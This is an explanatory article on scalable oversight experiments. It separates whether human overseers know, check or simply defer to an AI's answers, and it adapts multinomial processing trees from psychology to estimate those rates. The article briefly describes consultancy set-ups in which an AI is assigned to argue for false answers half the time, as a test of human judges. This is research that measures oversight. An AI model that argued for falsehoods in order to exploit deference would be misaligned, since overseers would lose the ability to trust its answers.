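# Knowing, checking or deferring: measuring what human overseers do in AI oversight experiments

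## Three ways an overseer can be right

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that has more knowledge than its supervisor. The problem arises because companies train AI models partly on human judgement. People score a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the people scoring cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is.

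*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions of scalable oversight, both in use. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of training a model well when people can look at only a little of what it does. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising a system that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Evidence on the second problem comes mainly from experiments. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method in production, at a time when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were reporting that AI wrote 75% or more of their new code.

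If nobody can tell whether the AI is right, nobody can score its supervisors either. Experimenters usually get around this with sandwiching, a design that Bowman and colleagues developed from a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The experimenters pick a task at which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the specialists, who only score the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training try to get sound medical advice from a model that has absorbed both good research and a lot of nonsense, and clinicians then grade the advice.

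In the full design, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are satisfied, the specialists grade it, and the researchers revise the method and repeat the process. The researchers want a method that would work the first time, with no specialist to catch the mistakes. Bowman and colleagues simplified this design by letting participants talk with the model but not retrain it, and by using an answer key instead of specialists. An answer key is cheap and objective, but it can establish only that the overseer, the person who must decide whether the AI's answer is right, ended up with the correct option.

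### Four set-ups

Four arrangements of overseer and AI recur in this research. The most relevant difference between them here is the score an overseer would get by always agreeing with the AI.

In assistance experiments, the overseer answers questions with help from an AI that nobody has told to mislead. Bowman and colleagues provided this help through open-ended chat. An overseer who always agrees with the AI gets the same score as the AI.

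In consultancy, a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time. The overseer, called the judge, questions the expert and then decides. A judge who always agrees with the expert scores 50%, the same as guessing. Michael and colleagues chose the even split partly to make consultancy comparable with debate, and partly to imitate the worst case of training on human scores, in which the model argues as hard for falsehoods as for truths. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) uses the same split for controversial factual claims.

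In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers, so that answer is right as often as the AI's answers usually are. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), where the judges were also language models, the AI was right 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues regard the chat experiment of Bowman and colleagues as close to open consultancy, and the two are much alike for an overseer inclined to agree.

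In debate, two experts argue for opposite answers before a judge. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The experts may be AI systems or, as in most of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, people playing their role. The judge can't just agree with "the AI", because the two experts contradict each other, and a judge who learns nothing from the arguments scores 50%.

### Knowing, verifying and deferring

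*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with an AI's help. One question was whether the lungs or the skin have a higher percentage of water (the lungs do). Suppose the AI answers "lungs" and three overseers submit the same answer. Ines studied anatomy and would have answered "lungs" without the AI. Omar didn't know, so he looked up both figures and found 83% for the lungs and 64% for the skin. Petra didn't know either, and accepted the AI's answer without checking it.

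All three get the point. Now let the AI answer "skin" instead. Ines and Omar still write "lungs", and Petra writes "skin".

Ines knows the answer herself. Knowing, *k*, is the probability that an overseer could give the right answer without the AI and without guessing. Omar finds the answer by checking. Verification, *v*, is the probability that an overseer who does not know the answer finds it this way. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the term in nearly the same way: verifying an answer means determining whether it is correct, so an inconclusive check does not count. Petra defers, which means she takes the AI's answer because the AI gave it. The truth-tracking rate, *T*, is the share of trials on which an overseer is right through knowing or verification, regardless of what the AI answers.

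An overseer can agree with the AI without deferring to it. On a two-option question, an overseer who neither knows the answer nor has verified the AI's might guess at random, which would match the AI's answer half the time. The siding rate, *b*, is the probability that an overseer who has neither known nor verified takes the AI's answer, for whatever reason. A rate near one half looks like guessing, while a rate near one is hard to explain without deference.

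Many sensible people would use selective deference, answering from their own knowledge where they have it and deferring everywhere else. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Confirmation Bias* that this mixed strategy produced some of the gains in the chat experiment. It can look very much like oversight. Suppose an AI is right on 75 of 100 two-option questions and is equally accurate whether or not the overseer knows the answer. The table gives the expected number of right answers (own calculation). Working alone, the overseer guesses on the questions they do not know. In the last column, the overseer verifies half of those questions, equally often where the AI is right and where it is wrong, and defers on the rest.

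| Questions the overseer knows | Overseer alone | AI alone | Selective deference | Verifying half of the unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 75 | 85 | 92.5 |
| 10 | 55 | 75 | 77.5 | 88.75 |
| 0 | 50 | 75 | 75 | 87.5 |

With 40 known questions, an overseer who never checks anything beats the AI by 10 points and their own unaided score by 15. As the questions get harder the advantage over the AI drains away, until only the AI's own accuracy remains. Questions that people cannot answer for themselves are the reason for wanting scalable oversight in the first place, so this is a bad place for a method to stop working. (The last column is probably too kind to verification, since harder questions tend to be harder to check as well.)

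Selective deference does worse when the AI's errors fall on questions the overseer does not know. If the AI were wrong on all 60 of those questions, selective deference would yield 40 right answers out of 100, fewer than the 50 expected from flipping a coin. Verifying half of the 60 would still yield 70 right answers.

### Hard cases

Partial knowledge is the hardest case to fit to the definitions. Someone who leans towards "lungs", and whose leanings are right 70% of the time, neither knows the answer nor guesses blindly. Over many questions, one can treat this person as knowing 40% of the answers and tossing a coin for the rest, which also gives 70% (own calculation). This works while the person answers alone. But if an AI disagrees, they may give up a hunch where they would have kept to a fact they were sure of, and then they are not right "whatever the AI says". The 40% may therefore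 overstate *k* once the AI is involved.

A person can know how to check an answer without already knowing the answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze, where the AI claims that a route to the exit exists and draws it, and the person traces the line to check it. Tracing requires some idea of what counts as a legal path, and this kind of background knowledge contributes to *v*.

The maze also shows that a check can be conclusive in only one direction. A legal path proves that a route exists, but an illegal path proves only that the AI's attempt failed, because a legal route may still exist.

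An overseer may also search for evidence and find only support for the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues had people research an AI's answers online for about 20 minutes per question, on subjects such as surgery and contract law. Confidence in the AI's answer went up after the research even when the answer was wrong. One participant, having found nothing that disputed a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in five experiments on news rather than AI. Finding no contradiction is good evidence when the search would have turned one up if it existed. The test is whether the overseer would also have accepted the other answer after searching, had the AI given it. If so, the overseer has sided with the AI,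 and the search does not count as verification even if the overseer was right.

An overseer can also trust an answer because of signs that the AI is usually reliable, such as a good record or a list of citations. This is still deference, though it may be perfectly reasonable. The overseer has evidence about the AI rather than the question, and would also accept a wrong answer that came with the same signs. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) saw this with an AI agent that browses the web. People who accepted its wrong answers often explained that its process had seemed "reasonable". A harder case is an AI that reports low confidence mostly when it is wrong. An overseer could then outscore the AI by rejecting its low-confidence answers, without examining a single question. That would be a useful skill, but it is not verification,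 because it works only as long as the confidence reports stay accurate.

In the last case, an overseer tries and fails to check the AI's answer, accepts it anyway, and turns out to be right. By the definitions above, this is deference. One participant in Recchia and colleagues' study, who understood little of the legal material, wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." The AI was wrong that time. Had it been right, the records would have shown twenty minutes of research followed by a correct answer, and most readers would have taken that for successful checking.

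### Attempted and successful checks

Researchers can observe attempts to check far more easily than successful checks. In the lungs-and-skin experiment, the software logged every click on the sources that accompanied some of the AI's answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports that 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Checking seems to have helped, but 63% of attempts to check a wrong AI answer still ended with the person answering wrongly, even though the sources tended to be accurate and relevant.

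If the people who clicked would otherwise have done as well as those who did not, and no click turned a right answer into a wrong one, then opening a source led about 17% of those who would have been wrong to the right answer (own calculation, 12.8 points out of 75.8). The first assumption is shaky, because participants chose whether to click, and the careful ones may have done better anyway. Still, this rough estimate gives an idea of how far *v* can fall below the rate of attempts.

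People may try to check even less often outside such experiments. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that the rates of hovering over references and clicking on them were below 25% on every chat system in its user study, although satisfaction was high.

Attempts to check, agreement with the AI and accuracy can also change separately. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. When the display showed how uncertain the AI was about each step of its reasoning, people searched the web and opened links less. Their agreement with the AI did not rise, and their accuracy did not reliably change. Measuring agreement alone would have missed the drop in checking. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found something similar when they redesigned the display of their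 agent's work. People located errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The study had only twelve participants, so this result is suggestive at best.

Click logs also miss checks that a reader can make without clicking. Asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the AI in the lungs-and-skin experiment wrongly answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader can divide the two figures and see that they contradict the answer. Participants who saw wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations were right 30.3% of the time, against 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. The contradiction proves that some part of the response is false, but a reader who rejects the answer because of the figures is still relying on the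 AI for those figures.

### Why accuracy does not reveal the strategy

Outside scalable oversight, researchers who study AI advice often ask whether people's reliance on it is "appropriate". Fok and Weld argue that the word covers two standards. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts a correct recommendation or rejects an incorrect one. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts the AI's recommendation if the AI is more likely than the person to be right, and rejects it otherwise.

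Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded standard, mainly because the outcome-graded one counts bad luck as a mistake. Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure of an answer and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the AI happens to be wrong this time, the outcome-graded standard classes the person's reliance as "inappropriate", which seems absurd. The outcome-graded standard is also a poor measure of how well the pair performs. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake sorting images into 1,000 classes, with 80% and 50% accuracy on their own. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them always tell when it is right. Each accepts the correct recommendations and works out the rest alone. Avery ends at 82% (the AI's 10%, plus 80% of the other 90%) and Blake at 55%, yet both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance.

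The strategy-graded standard has a drawback of its own for scalable oversight. Under it, an overseer is right if relying on the AI was a good bet, and Petra made a good bet if the AI is better at anatomy than she is. When the AI is assumed to be better and the overseer has only its record to go on, deferring every time counts as right, so an overseer can get a high mark for strategy without checking anything. Fok and Weld themselves note that deferring on past performance cannot make a pair perform better than its better member.

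The measures in common use do not fill the gap. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 16 of which reported the accuracy of final decisions. Ten followed what the review calls the traditional view, which counts any correct final answer as appropriate reliance, even from someone like Ines, who was right before the AI answered. Another ten recorded a first answer and looked only at cases where it differed from the AI's. This excludes people who already agreed with the AI, but if Omar and Petra both guess "skin" at first and then switch to the AI's "lungs", both count as relying correctly, whether or not they checked it. The measure also leaves out cases where the person and the AI agree at first, which can give the clearest evidence of checking. If Omar and the AI both answer "skin", and Omar then looks up the figures and changes to "lungs",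 only a successful check or a lucky change of mind can explain his correct answer.

Two overseers can have the same accuracy and the same acceptance and rejection rates even though one knows answers and the other verifies them. Suppose an AI is right on 75 of 100 two-option questions. One overseer knows 40 of the answers and defers on the other 60, while another knows none, verifies 40 and defers on the other 60. If the known and the verified questions are spread evenly over the AI's right and wrong answers, both overseers score 85, accept all 75 correct answers and reject 10 of the 25 wrong ones (own calculation). Their unaided answers would distinguish them, because working alone and guessing where they must, the first would get about 70 right and the second about 50.

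## Processing trees: estimating hidden steps from counts of answers

With an AI's help, an overseer who knows 40 answers and an overseer who verifies 40 can leave identical records of right and wrong answers. Psychologists run into this problem constantly, because different mental processes often lead to the same response. One of their tools for it is the multinomial processing tree, a model that explains counts of answers as the ends of branching hidden steps, each taken with some probability. ("Multinomial" is the name of the distribution that counts follow when every trial ends in one of several categories.)

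### Branches, counts and fit

Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch (2024), in *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models*, introduce the idea with a memory test. A person studies a list of words, then sees a mixture of old and new words and says for each whether it was on the list. The person recognises an old word with probability *D* and answers "yes". If recognition fails, the person guesses "yes" with probability *g*. The probability of a path through the tree is the product of the probabilities along it, and the probability of an answer is the sum over all the paths that end in it:

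P("yes" to an old word) = *D* + (1 − *D*)*g*

Suppose someone says "yes" to 80 of 100 old words. They may have recognised 80 and never guessed "yes" (*D* = 0.8, *g* = 0), or recognised 60 and guessed "yes" for half of the rest (*D* = 0.6, *g* = 0.5). More data on old words can't distinguish these cases. A parameter is identifiable if only one value of it could fit perfect data from the design, so old words alone identify neither *D* nor *g*. If people can only guess about new words, the share of "yes" answers to those words is *g*. If the same person says "yes" to 50 of 100 new words, then *g* = 0.5 and therefore *D* = 0.6 (own calculation).

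Researchers usually estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a pair of values for *D* and *g* is the probability of the observed counts if those values were true. In this example, it is proportional to *p*⁸⁰(1 − *p*)²⁰ × *g*⁵⁰(1 − *g*)⁵⁰, where *p* is the probability of "yes" to an old word. Software searches for the values of *D* and *g* that maximize the likelihood. Here they are *D* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.5, which reproduce both counts exactly.

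The exact match is no evidence for the model, because two adjustable parameters can match almost any two proportions. A model can be tested only if it has fewer parameters than there are free proportions. A type of trial with *J* possible answers contributes *J* − 1 free proportions, because the proportions must sum to 1. The degrees of freedom are the number of free proportions minus the number of parameters. The usual test statistic is *G*² = 2 Σ *O* ln(*O*/*E*), where *O* is the observed count in a category and *E* is the count expected under the fitted model. *G*² is zero for a perfect match, and the threshold for rejecting the model depends on the degrees of freedom.

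With a large sample, this test can reject a model over trivial deviations. For this reason, when the researchers in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* fitted a tree to 15,744 responses, they set the threshold for rejection at 0.001 instead of the usual 0.05. The result was *p* = 0.019, so they did not reject the model, though they would have at the usual threshold. They had also set some of the parameters equal to each other to make the model identifiable. This is common, but each equality is an assumption about people that could be false.

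A model can also fit well when its parameters are mislabelled. To guard against this, researchers change something in the experiment that should affect one step and check whether only that step's parameter changes. In studies of ratio bias, for example, people choose between a draw with 1 winning ticket in 10 and a draw with 9 in 100. Some choose the second, which has more winning tickets but worse odds. Researchers fitted a model with one parameter for analytic thinking and one for the intuitive pull of large numbers. Instructions to respond logically changed only the analytic parameter, while a preference for large numbers when the odds were equal showed up only in the intuitive parameter. This pattern would be unlikely if the labels were wrong.

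### Recognising a city and knowing its size

Psychologists have used a processing tree on a problem very similar to telling deference from knowledge. In the city-size task, people say which of two cities has more inhabitants, and also which cities they have heard of. According to the recognition heuristic, someone who has heard of only one of the two picks that one and ignores anything else they know. People usually do pick the recognised city, but they may do so because they know it has a major football team and infer its size from that. *Within-person adaptivity in frugal judgments from memory* points out that the share of choices that go to the recognised city can therefore overestimate use of the heuristic. Similarly, counting every agreement with an AI as deference can overestimate deference, because overseers may agree on the basis of their own knowledge.

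Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl (2010), in *One-Reason Decision Making Unveiled A Measurement Model of the Recognition Heuristic*, built a tree to remove this confound. Castela, Kellen and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of subjective recognition experiences on recognition heuristic use*, explain its structure. When a person recognises only one city of a pair, they use the heuristic with probability *r*. Otherwise they answer from knowledge, which has its own probability of being right. Pairs in which the recognised city is the smaller one are the most informative, because the heuristic always gives the wrong answer and knowledge may give the right one. Pairs in which the person recognises both cities also help to show how good their knowledge is, since recognition can't decide them. Across all types of pair, there are five free proportions and four parameters, leaving one degree of freedom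 to test the fit. In eight data sets, Hilbig and colleagues found that recognition alone could not account for people's choices.

Castela and colleagues enlarged the tree to test whether people rely less on recognition when they know something else about the recognised city, and found that they rely on it more. Averaged over 16 data sets, *r* was 0.77 for cities people knew something about and 0.57 for cities they only recognised. In 12 of the 16 data sets, a comparison of models favoured the view that people go by the strength of their memory.

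That result has another possible reading, because the parameter *r* includes any choice of the recognised city made whether or not that city is larger. As Castela and colleagues note, knowledge about a recognised city will usually favour it, because the person knows nothing about the other one. Someone who reasons every time that "it has an airport, so it must be bigger" is using knowledge, but would give the same answers as someone using the heuristic. Similarly, an overseer who studies the AI's argument carefully, and finds it equally convincing whether it is true or false, adds to the siding rate just as Petra does when she accepts an answer without reading it.

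### The oversight tree

The tree for oversight puts knowing (*k*) first, then verification (*v*), then siding (*b*). On a two-option question it has four paths.

| Path | Probability | If the AI is right | If the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | *k* | right | right |
| Does not know, verifies | (1 − *k*)*v* | right | right |
| Does neither, sides with the AI | (1 − *k*)(1 − *v*)*b* | right | wrong |
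| Does neither, takes the other option | (1 − *k*)(1 − *v*)(1 − *b*) | wrong | right |

The two paths that end in a right answer whatever the AI says add up to the truth-tracking rate, *T* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*v*. Let *h* be the overseer's accuracy when the AI is right and *w* their accuracy when it is wrong. Then:

*h* = *T* + (1 − *T*)*b*

*w* = *T* + (1 − *T*)(1 − *b*)

Adding the two lines removes *b*, because siding with the AI gains as much when the AI is right as it loses when the AI is wrong. The sum is 1 + *T*, and so:

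*T* = *h* + *w* − 1

*b* = (*h* − *T*) / (1 − *T*)

Suppose overseers get 270 of 300 questions right when the AI is right, and 60 of 100 right when it is wrong. Then *h* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.6, which gives *T* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8. They track the truth on half of the questions and take the AI's answer on 80% of the rest (own calculation, assuming *T* and *b* are the same whether the AI is right or wrong).

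If the trials are independent, the standard error of *T* is √(0.9 × 0.1/300 + 0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 0.05, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.40 to 0.60. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from the 100 trials on which the AI was wrong (own calculation). An experiment with an accurate AI can have thousands of trials and still estimate truth-tracking imprecisely, because the AI is seldom wrong. Schmidt, Erdfelder and Heck (2025), in *How to develop, test, and extend multinomial processing tree models*, explain how to calculate in advance how many responses a tree needs.

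Psychologists have long used the same algebra under the name process dissociation. *Automatic and Controlled Components of Judgment and Decision Making* (Ferreira, Garcia-Marques and colleagues, 2006) applied it to judgement under uncertainty. It is also used with the weapon identification task, in which a person sees a face and then says whether the next picture shows a gun or a tool. If Black faces pull people towards "gun", the pull helps when the object is a gun and hurts when it is a tool. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* defines controlled processing as the rate of correct answers where the pull helps, minus the rate of errors where it hurts. With an AI's answer in place of the face, this difference is *h* − (1 − *w*), which equals *T*. The automatic part is (1 − *w*)/(1 − *T*), which equals *b*.

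With *L* options, an overseer who neither knows, verifies nor sides with the AI has *L* − 1 other options to choose from. If they choose among these at random, *w* becomes *T* + (1 − *T*)(1 − *b*)/(*L* − 1), and the solution is:

*T* = (*h* + (*L* − 1)*w* − 1) / (*L* − 1)

With *L* answer options, the formula for *b* stays the same, but pure guessing means *b* = 1/*L* instead of one half. Extra options also make the model easier to test. With two options there are two free proportions and two parameters, and the only result that could contradict the tree is *h* + *w* below 1. With four options, a wrong answer on a trial where the AI is wrong may be the AI's answer or one of two others. If *T* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8, overseers should choose the AI's answer on 40% of those trials and one of the other two wrong answers on about 7% (own calculation). A clear departure from such predictions would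 mean the tree is wrong somewhere. For example, overseers who can rule out one option and then guess among the others don't fit any of its paths.

The assumption that *b* is the same for right and wrong AI answers needs more attention than it usually gets. Overseers might know nothing and verify nothing, but side with the AI 90% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, because its wrong answers sound less confident. Then *h* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.5, and the formula estimates that they track the truth on 40% of questions (own calculation). If the AI states its confidence, researchers can reduce this problem by estimating *T* separately at each level of confidence, but they can't do much about cues they haven't noticed.

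### What the design has to supply

Many papers report a single figure, the overseer's overall accuracy. If the AI is right on a share *p* of two-option questions, overall accuracy is:

*A* = *T* + (1 − *T*)(*pb* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*))

This is one equation with two unknowns, or three if *T* is split into *k* and *v*, so accuracy alone doesn't determine any of them. The overseers in the example above scored 82.5% with an AI that was right 75% of the time. *T* would be 0.30 if they always sided with the AI when they had no answer of their own, and 0.65 if they guessed (own calculation).

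When the AI is right exactly half the time, as in consultancy, *b* drops out of the equation and *T* = 2*A* − 1 (own calculation). A judge's overall accuracy in consultancy is therefore much more informative than an overseer's accuracy with a generally reliable assistant, although it still doesn't determine *b*.

When the AI is usually right, accuracy can rise just because people follow it more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice that was right 75% of the time. Outcome-graded appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with the plainest presentation to 66.9% with the fullest. The conditions differed in how often people followed the AI, but not in how well they told correct advice from flawed advice. Following both right and wrong advice about 10 percentage points more often would account for the whole gain (own calculation). If the AI had been right half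 the time, the same change in behaviour would have produced no gain.

Splitting accuracy by whether the AI was right gives *T* and *b*, but not *k* and *v* separately, because *k* and *v* affect *h* and *w* only through *T*. Different pairs of *k* and *v* with the same *T* therefore give the same expected counts. Separating them requires unaided answers to comparable questions. Someone working alone either knows the answer or guesses, so they are right with probability *u* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*L*. This gives *k* = (*Lu* − 1)/(*L* − 1), and then *v* = (*T* − *k*)/(1 − *k*). The table shows how much these estimates depend on *u* for the overseers with *h* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.6 on two-option questions (own calculation).

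| Accuracy when working alone | Knowing, *k* | Verification, *v* |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 65% | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0 |

All three rows are consistent with the same assisted answers. In the top row, checking accounts for all of the overseers' performance beyond siding, while in the bottom row they checked nothing successfully.

"Comparable" has to cover web access as well as the difficulty of the questions. If the people working alone may search the web, then Omar, who looked up the water content of lungs and skin, would have found the answer without the AI, and his search counts towards *k*. If they may not, the same search counts towards *v* when he does it with the AI's answer in front of him. Neither choice is wrong, but a high *v* measured against a baseline without web access may mostly reflect the effect of having the web.

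Experimenters can assign the AI's errors at random by preparing a right and a wrong AI answer to each question and letting chance decide which one an overseer sees. Overseers then know as much, on average, about the questions on which the AI is wrong as about those on which it is right. They may still verify right and wrong answers at different rates, because refuting a wrong answer can be easier or harder than confirming a right one. The errors are also artificial, and a planted mistake may be easier to catch than one the AI would have made itself.

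Recording the overseer's answer both before and after they see the AI's measures verification more directly. The relevant cases are two-option questions on which the overseer's first answer and the AI's answer are both wrong, and therefore the same. If overseers correct 20% of these shared mistakes, *v* is at most 0.2 on those questions, and it is close to 0.2 if people who don't check rarely abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed. Such questions are probably harder than average. Committing to an answer first may also change how people treat the AI's, so the estimate may not apply to overseers who see the AI's answer straight away.

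None of this would show that the parameters measure the processes they are named after, so the tree needs the same kind of validation as the ratio-bias model. Telling some overseers that the AI has an excellent record should raise *b*. If it also lowers *T*, people are checking less or giving up things they know, and researchers could not treat *b* as independent of *T*. Taking away the sources should lower *v* without changing unaided accuracy on questions answered from memory.

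### When the AI's mistakes fall on hard questions

Most experiments use the AI's natural errors, and questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. Let *T*₁ be the truth-tracking rate on questions the AI gets right and *T*₀ the rate on questions it gets wrong. On two-option questions, the formula *h* + *w* − 1 then gives:

(1 − *b*)*T*₁ + *bT*₀

This is a weighted average, and the weights depend on how much people side with the AI. When *b* is close to 1, almost all the weight falls on the questions the AI got wrong. An overseer who sides with the AI whenever they have nothing better to go on is right on every question the AI gets right, so their answers to those questions can't be used to measure what they know.

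Suppose *T*₁ = 0.5, *T*₀ = 0.2 and *b* = 0.9, with an AI that is right 75% of the time. The true average of *T* is 0.425, but the formula gives 0.23, and it puts *b* slightly too high, at about 0.94 (own calculation). The next step, estimating *v*, makes the error worse. If all of this truth-tracking comes from knowledge, the unaided baseline over all questions gives *k* = 0.425, and *v* comes out at −0.34, which is impossible for a probability. A smaller mismatch would be more dangerous, because it could hide real verification without producing an impossible estimate.

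A baseline split by the AI's correctness helps here. Let *k*₁ and *k*₀ be the knowing rates on questions the AI gets right and wrong, each calculated from unaided answers. If verification and siding are equally likely on both kinds of question, then with two options:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *h*)/(1 − *k*₁) − (1 − *w*)/(1 − *k*₀)

In the example this gives *v* = 0, as it should (own derivation). Equal verification remains a doubtful assumption, though.

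*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares aided with unaided accuracy on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. The AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy well above the unaided level on the 46 and made no meaningful difference on the 76. The paper interprets this as a sign of overreliance. With two options, though, always siding with the AI would have pushed accuracy on the 76 below the unaided level. With many options, accuracy has less room to fall because an unaided guess is seldom right. A lack of gain when the AI is wrong can therefore be a bad or a fairly good sign, depending on the number of options.

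The lower estimate can be the more useful one, because a supervisor of AI systems may care most about *T*₀, the chance of seeing the truth on the questions that the AI actually gets wrong. Random errors give a cleaner estimate of *T*, but it covers many questions that the AI would have answered correctly.

### Pooling people

So far the equations have treated all the overseers as one person. Researchers often do the same by adding up everyone's answers before fitting a tree. Erdfelder and colleagues showed that the pooled estimates equal the averages of the individual ones, however much people differ, if no parameter occurs more than once on a path and parameters on the same path vary independently between people. A repeated parameter breaks this equality because the average of a square is not the square of the average. The oversight tree has no repeated parameters.

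Independence is less likely, because people who check carefully probably also side with the AI less when a check fails. Suppose half of the overseers have *T* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, while the other half have *T* = 0 and *b* = 1. If everyone sees the same mix of right and wrong AI answers, the pooled figures on two-option questions are *h* = 0.95 and *w* = 0.45. They give *T* = 0.4, exactly the average. The pooled *b* is 0.92, although the average is 0.75, because the overseers with the lower *T* contribute most of the trials on which *b* applies (own calculation). Pooling thus preserves the average *T* even when *T* and *b* are correlated. But no one in this group has a *T* near 0.4, which matters to an organisation choosing whom to employ as an overseer.

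The bias from pooling is usually small. Erdfelder and colleagues simulated a memory model under 8,910 combinations of conditions and found the bias negligible for practical purposes unless the parameters' standard deviations across people exceeded 0.15. *MPT multiverse* (2024) compared methods on 164 published data sets with 13,956 participants. According to Erdfelder and colleagues, its estimates from pooled, individual and intermediate analyses differed by less than 0.04 on average.

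Pooling data across participants makes the standard errors too small, and the *G*² test can then reject a model that is true of every participant. In one simulation with 100 participants and 40 items each, the test falsely rejected the model more than 50% of the time, against an intended 5%. Fitting the model to each person separately avoids this, but estimates from a handful of answers can be systematically wrong, and averaging them does not cancel an error that goes in the same direction for everyone. This could be a problem for experiments in which each question takes 20 minutes, because each person can answer only a few.

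Hierarchical models give each person their own parameters but treat these as draws from a common distribution, so the estimates for people with few answers also draw on everyone else's data. *Random Effects Multinomial Processing Tree Models* (Nestler and Erdfelder, 2023) describes a version in which some parameters can vary between people while others stay fixed, and a person's characteristics can help predict the ones that vary. An oversight study could use this to find out whether training in the subject raises *k*, *v* or both. Some hierarchical models also estimate whether people with a high *T* tend to have a low *b*. If overseers fall into a few distinct types, a model with classes of people may describe them better than one with a smooth distribution.

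### The same counts from steps in another order

In the oversight tree, siding comes last, after knowledge and checking have failed. A person may instead lean towards the AI's answer on reading it and sometimes correct that lean afterwards. With two options and a right AI answer, this person is right if they lean towards the answer (*b*) or lean away and then correct themselves ((1 − *b*)*T*). These add up to *T* + (1 − *T*)*b*, which is the same *h* as before, and *w* is also unchanged.

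The weapon identification task has this ambiguity as well. *Extensions of multinomial processing tree models for continuous variables* (Gutkin and Heck, 2025) compares a tree in which control comes first, and bias determines the answer only if control fails, with a tree in which bias comes first and control may override it. The trees are algebraically identical, so they fit any set of counts equally well. *Cognitive processes underlying the weapon identification task* (Laukenmann, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2023) compares four such models using response times as well as counts, because only response times can distinguish these two orders.

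The order matters for improving oversight, even though *T* and *b* have the same values either way. If the lean comes first, hiding the AI's answer until the overseer has thought about the question could prevent it. If people turn to the AI only when their own efforts fail, hiding the answer would do little, and making answers easier to check would probably help more.

A third arrangement, close to the recognition-heuristic model, does affect the split between knowing and verification. Suppose overseers adopt the AI's answer on 30% of questions without consulting their own knowledge. On the other 70% they work alone, know the answer 71% of the time and otherwise guess. Their scores would be *h* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.6, and *T* would be 0.5, all as in the earlier example (own calculation). But their unaided baseline would give *k* = 0.71, so *v* would be −0.75. This impossible value suggests that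 people are giving up correct answers of their own when they see the AI's. If they also verified some answers, the two effects would partly cancel, and the estimate of *v* would be too low. A calculated *v* near zero therefore doesn't prove that nobody checked anything, unless there is reason to think people kept the answers they knew.

### Models fitted to advice so far

Nobody appears to have published a processing tree fitted to the accuracy of people overseeing an AI or taking its advice. The closest use is in a conference talk by Höhs, Rebholz and Hütter, *Who Gave You This Bad Advice?* In their experiment, 495 people read 48 pieces of advice on 24 topics related to a doctor's job, half from a doctor and half from a lawyer. They then made their own estimates and said who had given each piece. The tree measures how well they remembered the sources, not whether they checked the advice.

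*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser as a sum of paths, much as a processing tree would. The pair is right if both were right at first, if the person was right and rejects wrong advice, or if the person was wrong and accepts correct advice. The sum omits cases in which both were wrong at first and the person ends up right, which are the best evidence of verification. It also multiplies the person's accuracy by the AI's, which assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. That assumption fails when both tend to get the same questions wrong.

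*Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior* (Marques Mourato and Boidot, 2026) models how advice changes people's classifications, using an existing set of image judgements and new data from sonar analysts. The analysts decided whether objects on the seabed were mines, with advice from two humans and one AI. The model is meant to predict how advice will influence decisions and does not separate knowing an answer from checking one.

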